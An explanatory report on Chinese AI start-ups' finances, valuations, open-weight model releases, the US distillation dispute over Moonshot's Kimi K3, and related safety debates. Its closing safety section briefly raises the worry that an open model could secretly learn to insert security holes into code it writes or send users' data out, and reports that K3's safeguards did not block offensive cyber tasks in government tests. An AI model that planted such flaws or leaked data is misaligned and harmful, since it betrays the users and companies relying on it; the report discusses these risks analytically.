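Both companies' revenue grew fast, but their losses were much larger than their revenue. According to Fortune, Zhipu's revenue rose 132% in 2025 to 724mn yuan ($105mn), and it lost 4.7bn yuan, about 6.5 times its revenue.

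MiniMax's losses are harder to interpret. It lost $512mn in the first nine months of 2025 on sales of $53mn, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, yet reported an adjusted loss of only $250mn for the whole year. Adjusted figures leave out items the company considers unrepresentative. For a start-up about to list, these often include a rise in the value of shares that investors can sell back to it. Accountants treat such shares as a debt, so the company can report a bigger loss because investors think it is worth more. If that explains the gap at MiniMax, the adjusted loss is the better guide to its spending. That loss was still three times its revenue.

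Zhipu's market value had little to do with its accounts.

| 2026 | Zhipu's market value or share price |
|---|---|
| January, at the offer price | $6.5bn |
| 29 May, highest price of the day | $112bn |
| 22 June | over HK$1tn (about $128bn) |
| July, after the launch of Kimi K3 | shares down 40% in two days |
| Early September | $66bn |

FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution* calculated that, at the May peak, the shares cost more than 17 times their offer price and the company was valued at over 1,000 times its 2025 sales. By 12 June investors had become less optimistic, but ten days later Zhipu's market value passed HK$1tn after it released its GLM-5.2 model, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). Moonshot's release of K3 was followed by the two-day fall that Fortune (2026) reported. Investors were mostly reacting to whichever company had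 the newest impressive model. Zhipu and MiniMax shares dropped again in October when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, as IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported. On 25 November Zhipu fell by more than 10% during the day and MiniMax by more than 8%, according to Yicai's *港股大模型股震荡走低* (2026), which gives no reason.

Zhipu's ownership probably made the swings worse. Of its 445.8 million shares in June, 224.5 million were unlisted, according to *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), which it filed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, its English name until July. The shares it sold in January were only about 8% of the total. A lock-up, which stops existing holders from selling, runs until January 2027, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*. With so few shares available to trade, a modest amount of buying can raise the price a lot. Market value is that price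 multiplied by the total number of shares, including those nobody can sell. On this basis, the shares held by Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, were worth about $7.7bn in late June, though all of them were unlisted.

Zhipu could still sell new shares at the high price. In July, shortly before the K3 launch, it set out to raise HK$31.4bn ($4bn), as Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. That was seven times what it had sought in January, and twice the funding that all of China's generative AI start-ups had disclosed in the first four months of 2024. In June, its shareholders had also approved a second listing in Shanghai, from which Zhipu hoped to raise about 15bn yuan, IT之家 reported.

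### Moonshot's fundraising in 2026

Moonshot's valuation rose almost as fast, although the company was not listed. Investors valued it at $4.3bn in December 2025 and more than $20bn the following May, and by June it was seeking funding at a $30bn valuation, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍*. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that the company raised $3.5bn in July at a valuation of $35bn, after originally seeking $1bn to $2bn. It reportedly closed another round in October at about $50bn, 20 times its February 2024 valuation.

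Sacra puts the October valuation at roughly 50 times annualised revenue, which implies that Moonshot's revenue was running at about $1bn a year in August. If so, that rate was far above Zhipu's and MiniMax's 2025 sales. But Moonshot has not published accounts, and multiplying one good month by 12 gives a less reliable figure than a year's audited revenue. Its target of $2bn by the end of 2026 is also for annualised revenue.

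Moonshot's money still came largely from Chinese technology groups and the state. Alibaba and Tencent were shareholders, and Meituan and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile invested in the round of more than $2bn in May, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot originally used an overseas holding company, which makes it easier for foreign funds to invest. Osawa explains in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that new Chinese rules required the company to unwind this structure before it could apply for a listing.

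Moonshot filed confidentially in Hong Kong around the start of September and hoped to raise $3bn, according to sources quoted in DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. A week later it was reportedly considering Shanghai as well. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes this to Moonshot's need for cash and the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. K3 had attracted more users than Moonshot's computers could comfortably serve, which raised its costs. Sacra now expects the Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2027.

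### Mergers, exits or narrower ambitions

The reporting describes no mergers among the six AI tigers, so "consolidation", which usually means companies merging or buying each other, is a poor description of what happened to them. The closest case is 01.ai, where staff moved to Alibaba Cloud but the company carried on separately.

01.ai and Baichuan narrowed their ambitions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, described a "culling" after DeepSeek's breakthrough, in which weaker developers retreated. "Retreat" describes these two companies more accurately than "culling", since both stayed in business.

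In May 2024, the FT included 01.ai among its four leading start-ups, while the South China Morning Post listed Baichuan instead. Both lists included Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three that later attracted billions of dollars. Zhipu's ambitions, if anything, grew. In July 2026, it was still putting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, ahead of quick profits, according to *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026).

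Few people expected this in early 2025. TMTPost reported that Wu Shichun, the founding partner of the investment firm Plum Ventures, called many of the AI unicorns "unipigs", meaning companies that raise a lot of money but struggle to earn any. The term fairly described Zhipu's and MiniMax's accounts at the time, but it was bad investment advice, at least for anyone who could have bought into Moonshot.

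Outright exits are the hardest to judge because they were most likely among the 250 or so lesser-known start-ups in IT Juzi's 2024 count, and the FT's follow-up in March 2025 covered only well-known companies.

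## Open-weight models: from borrowing to supplying

A Financial Times survey in May 2024, which The Irish Times also carried, described many Chinese start-ups as relying on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Two employees at AI start-ups gave limited computing power as a key reason. 01.ai had built its Yi models on Llama's architecture, and several ranked high on the leaderboards of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

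Relying on Llama could mean copying its architecture, or design, or using its trained weights. A company that copied only the design avoided the experiments needed to find one that worked, a process Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester called "very resource-intensive", but it still had to pay for pre-training. A company that downloaded the weights and trained them a little further could skip pre-training too. Only companies that did their own pre-training were learning to manage without Meta, and the FT did not say how many start-ups had taken each approach.

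### Qwen overtakes Llama

In May 2024, one investor in China told the FT that the country's companies were "not good at fundamental tech itself" but very good at following whatever emerged in the United States. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63% of the new models adapted from existing ones and posted on the site were based on Chinese models. Developers also had few good American open models to choose from. On 4 December 2025, 22 open models from five Chinese companies ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the highest-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena.

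Meinhardt and colleagues put Chinese developers' share of all Hugging Face downloads at 17.1% in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. By April 2026 Qwen alone had more than half of worldwide downloads of open models, according to a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke in the Taipei Times. Qwen is unlikely to have grown that fast, so the two figures probably measure different things. Neither measures the number of users, because a server that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year and a single download can supply a service with thousands of customers.

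Token counts are closer to actual use. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five models that processed the most tokens each week on OpenRouter in July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, and none was a Qwen or Kimi model. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

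Several American companies have said they use Chinese open models. The coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, Fortune (2026) reported. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Outside the United States, Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. Thorbecke also cites an estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among the companies that pitch to the firm and use open models, 80% use Chinese ones.

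### Why companies give models away

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, lists five factors. Two of them, cheap training and state-led funding, explain how companies can afford to give models away. The other three are motives: gaining prestige, damaging American rivals' revenue and selling Chinese cloud services.

Alibaba has the clearest interest in selling cloud services, because anyone who downloads Qwen needs chips to run it. Forrester lists Olcott's February 2025 report under the headline *Alibaba Shares Jump 14% After Pledge To Invest ‘Aggressively’ In AI*. On 24 February Alibaba (2025) gave the amount, saying it would spend at least Rmb380bn ($53bn) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than in the previous decade.

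Later that year Alibaba's cloud revenue rose by 26% in a quarter and its revenue from AI products more than doubled, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Shares Soar as AI Spending Tops $50 Billion*. The growth could have come from free models bringing in cloud customers or from companies simply wanting to rent more chips, and the totals don't separate the two. A company that builds on Qwen can also run the model on Amazon's machines or its own instead of Alibaba's cloud.

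Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek have no large cloud business to promote. They hope that developers who get to know a free model will later pay for support or for access to the company's own service. In its licence for Kimi K2, Moonshot asks for credit only from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20mn in monthly revenue. Releasing a model on these terms is a cheap way for a little-known company to gain recognition abroad, and the list of American users suggests it worked. It is much less clear how many of those users became paying customers. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that it remained to be seen how lucrative such strategies would be.

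Baidu released its weights under pressure. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but few people subscribed to Baidu's chatbot once free alternatives appeared. The company dropped the subscription and in June 2025 released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

Two months before that release, Olcott reported on Li's speech at Baidu's developer conference. "The market for text models is shrinking," Li said, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *Baidu founder highlights ‘shrinking’ demand for DeepSeek’s text-based AI*. He added that DeepSeek's model made things up more often than other Chinese models and was slower and more expensive. Li was launching two models that also handled images, audio and video, so he had good reason to criticize a rival that handled only text. Mukherjee (2025) noted in *DeepSeek demand shrinking* that Baidu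 had meanwhile built DeepSeek's models into its search engine, maps and business platform.

Li was criticising text-only models when his company was about to release open models of its own. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Zhipu, did add models that handle images. But the market for text has not shrunk. Computer code is text, and coding agents are now among the heaviest users of AI. DeepSeek was still one of OpenRouter's five most used developers 15 months after Li's speech.

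### Alibaba's proprietary models and the cost of training

In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company remained "committed to open-sourcing Qwen", according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Stock Jumps After Chinese Tech Titan Shares AI Advances*. In spring 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud, as it had with some earlier models, such as Qwen2.5-Max. Zhipu also kept its GLM-5-Turbo proprietary, and by then several of the big developers were releasing both open and proprietary models.

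| Company | Examples with open weights | Examples without |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.5-Omni |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5, GLM-5.2 | GLM-5-Turbo |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | Ernie 5.0 |
| ByteDance | Seed-Coder, UI-TARS-1.5 | Seedance 2.0 |

Thorbecke's statement that ByteDance had always kept its models closed is true of its main commercial models, but Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists several smaller ones that the company has released.

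*China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, attributes the change to the teams' need to make money. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens to run, and its developer charges $15 to recover the cost of training. Another company can download the weights, charge $7 and still make a profit, because it did not pay for the training. The more popular the model, the more companies will try this.

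A developer can sustain this if someone else pays for the training. Takshashila stresses state-led funding, while ChinaTalk found that Beijing praised open source without providing the money. ChinaTalk is more accurate on subsidies, since Meinhardt and colleagues also found that the state had mostly created favourable conditions and had not paid developers directly. Foreign investors did not fill the gap. ChinaTalk estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100mn into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with some $15bn into Anthropic and OpenAI.

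ChinaTalk's headline nevertheless overstated the change. Thorbecke's prediction of a mixture of open and proprietary releases has been more accurate so far. In June Zhipu released GLM-5.2, then one of the best open models, and in July Moonshot promised to give away its most expensive model yet. Both companies were still losing money or raising it from investors, so neither has shown that a company can give away its best model and pay for the next one out of sales.

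### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The company said the model's 2.8tn parameters made it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. A Financial Times profile of Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, called the launch a "DeepSeek moment", according to Techmeme's *A profile of Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI*.

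People downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times in the week after the launch, three times as often as the week before, according to estimates cited by Chan and O'Brien (2026) in *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it was so short of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

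Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Reports from that month do not show whether it met the date. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. A customer in Ohio, for example, could then run K3 on an American cloud company's chips, which Moonshot could not legally buy.

This makes up for a shortage of inference chips, but the cloud company would collect the customer's money, and Moonshot would get a share only if its licence required one. At the launch, Moonshot had not said what the licence would be.

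Open weights do not help with the shortage of chips for training, because outside hosts only run finished models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The American rental rule of November 2026 could end that access.

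### The distillation dispute

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of having "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gives similar answers. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he also accused the company of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

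Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distillation in February, and Olcott had remarked on a similar complaint from OpenAI about DeepSeek in January 2025.

Kratsios wrote that the government had "information", but the reports of his post include none of it. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, objected that Fable had been public only since 1 July, which left two weeks to collect the data, train the model and release it. But Moonshot may have had an earlier opportunity, because Fable had been online before the US government forced its withdrawal in June. Moonshot could also have pre-trained K3 on other data and used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training.

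Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had a better argument. If distillation were enough to produce a model like K3, he said, other developers could easily catch up by training on K3's own outputs, and they have not. This suggests that distillation explains only part of K3's quality, though it does not clear Moonshot of the charge.

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, in translation). The ministry named no American company, but Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The two cases differ, however, because Moonshot had released K2.5 for others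 to use and adapt, whereas Kratsios alleged that Moonshot got Fable's answers covertly.

Kratsios made a similar distinction, calling ordinary distillation "vital" to open innovation but objecting to covert distillation on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which would bar American suppliers from selling to Moonshot without a licence, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter in favour of open models the same week. The ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

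By November, American AI companies were clamping down on distillation while Washington restricted chip rentals. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* called the outlook for Chinese developers "dire". The next generation of Chinese models should show how much those developers had depended on distillation or rented chips.

### Safety and security

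Companies considering a Chinese model worry about what it may contain. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a May 2025 post by Lambert that Willison quoted, argues that many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own machines. Without the training data, a buyer cannot rule out that a model has learned to insert security holes into the code it writes. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, also worries that models might "phone home" with users' data. Weights are only numbers and cannot send anything by themselves, so this risk is more realistic when a company gives a model internet access and lets it act as an agent.

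Governments worry more about misuse. British and American officials tested K3 before the planned release of its weights and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking vulnerable software, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. TechInformed reported that K3 did not run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving part of Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network, but the testers had built in a route for the attacker and the network had no defenders.

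K3's safeguards did not block any of this offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company that runs a proprietary model can add safeguards later or ban an abusive customer, but it has no such control over other people's copies of a model whose weights it has published.

Thorbecke replied that attackers would still need "immense computing resources" to run the largest models, and that openness lets more people find flaws. Her first point is doubtful. At four bits per parameter, a compact format Moonshot has used before, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen Nvidia H100 chips can hold that, and renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost $45 an hour, which would not deter a criminal gang. Her second point is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them, since nobody can make every user install a corrected version.

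K3's weak results are more reassuring, but they may not stay weak for long. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had found a shrinking gap in cyber ability between open and closed models during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells proprietary models, but the finding is the institute's. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that a serious accident or security threat could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly.

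Olcott's articles on cheap models, Alibaba's investment and Baidu's change of course treat openness as a business decision. None appears to discuss the argument over misuse.
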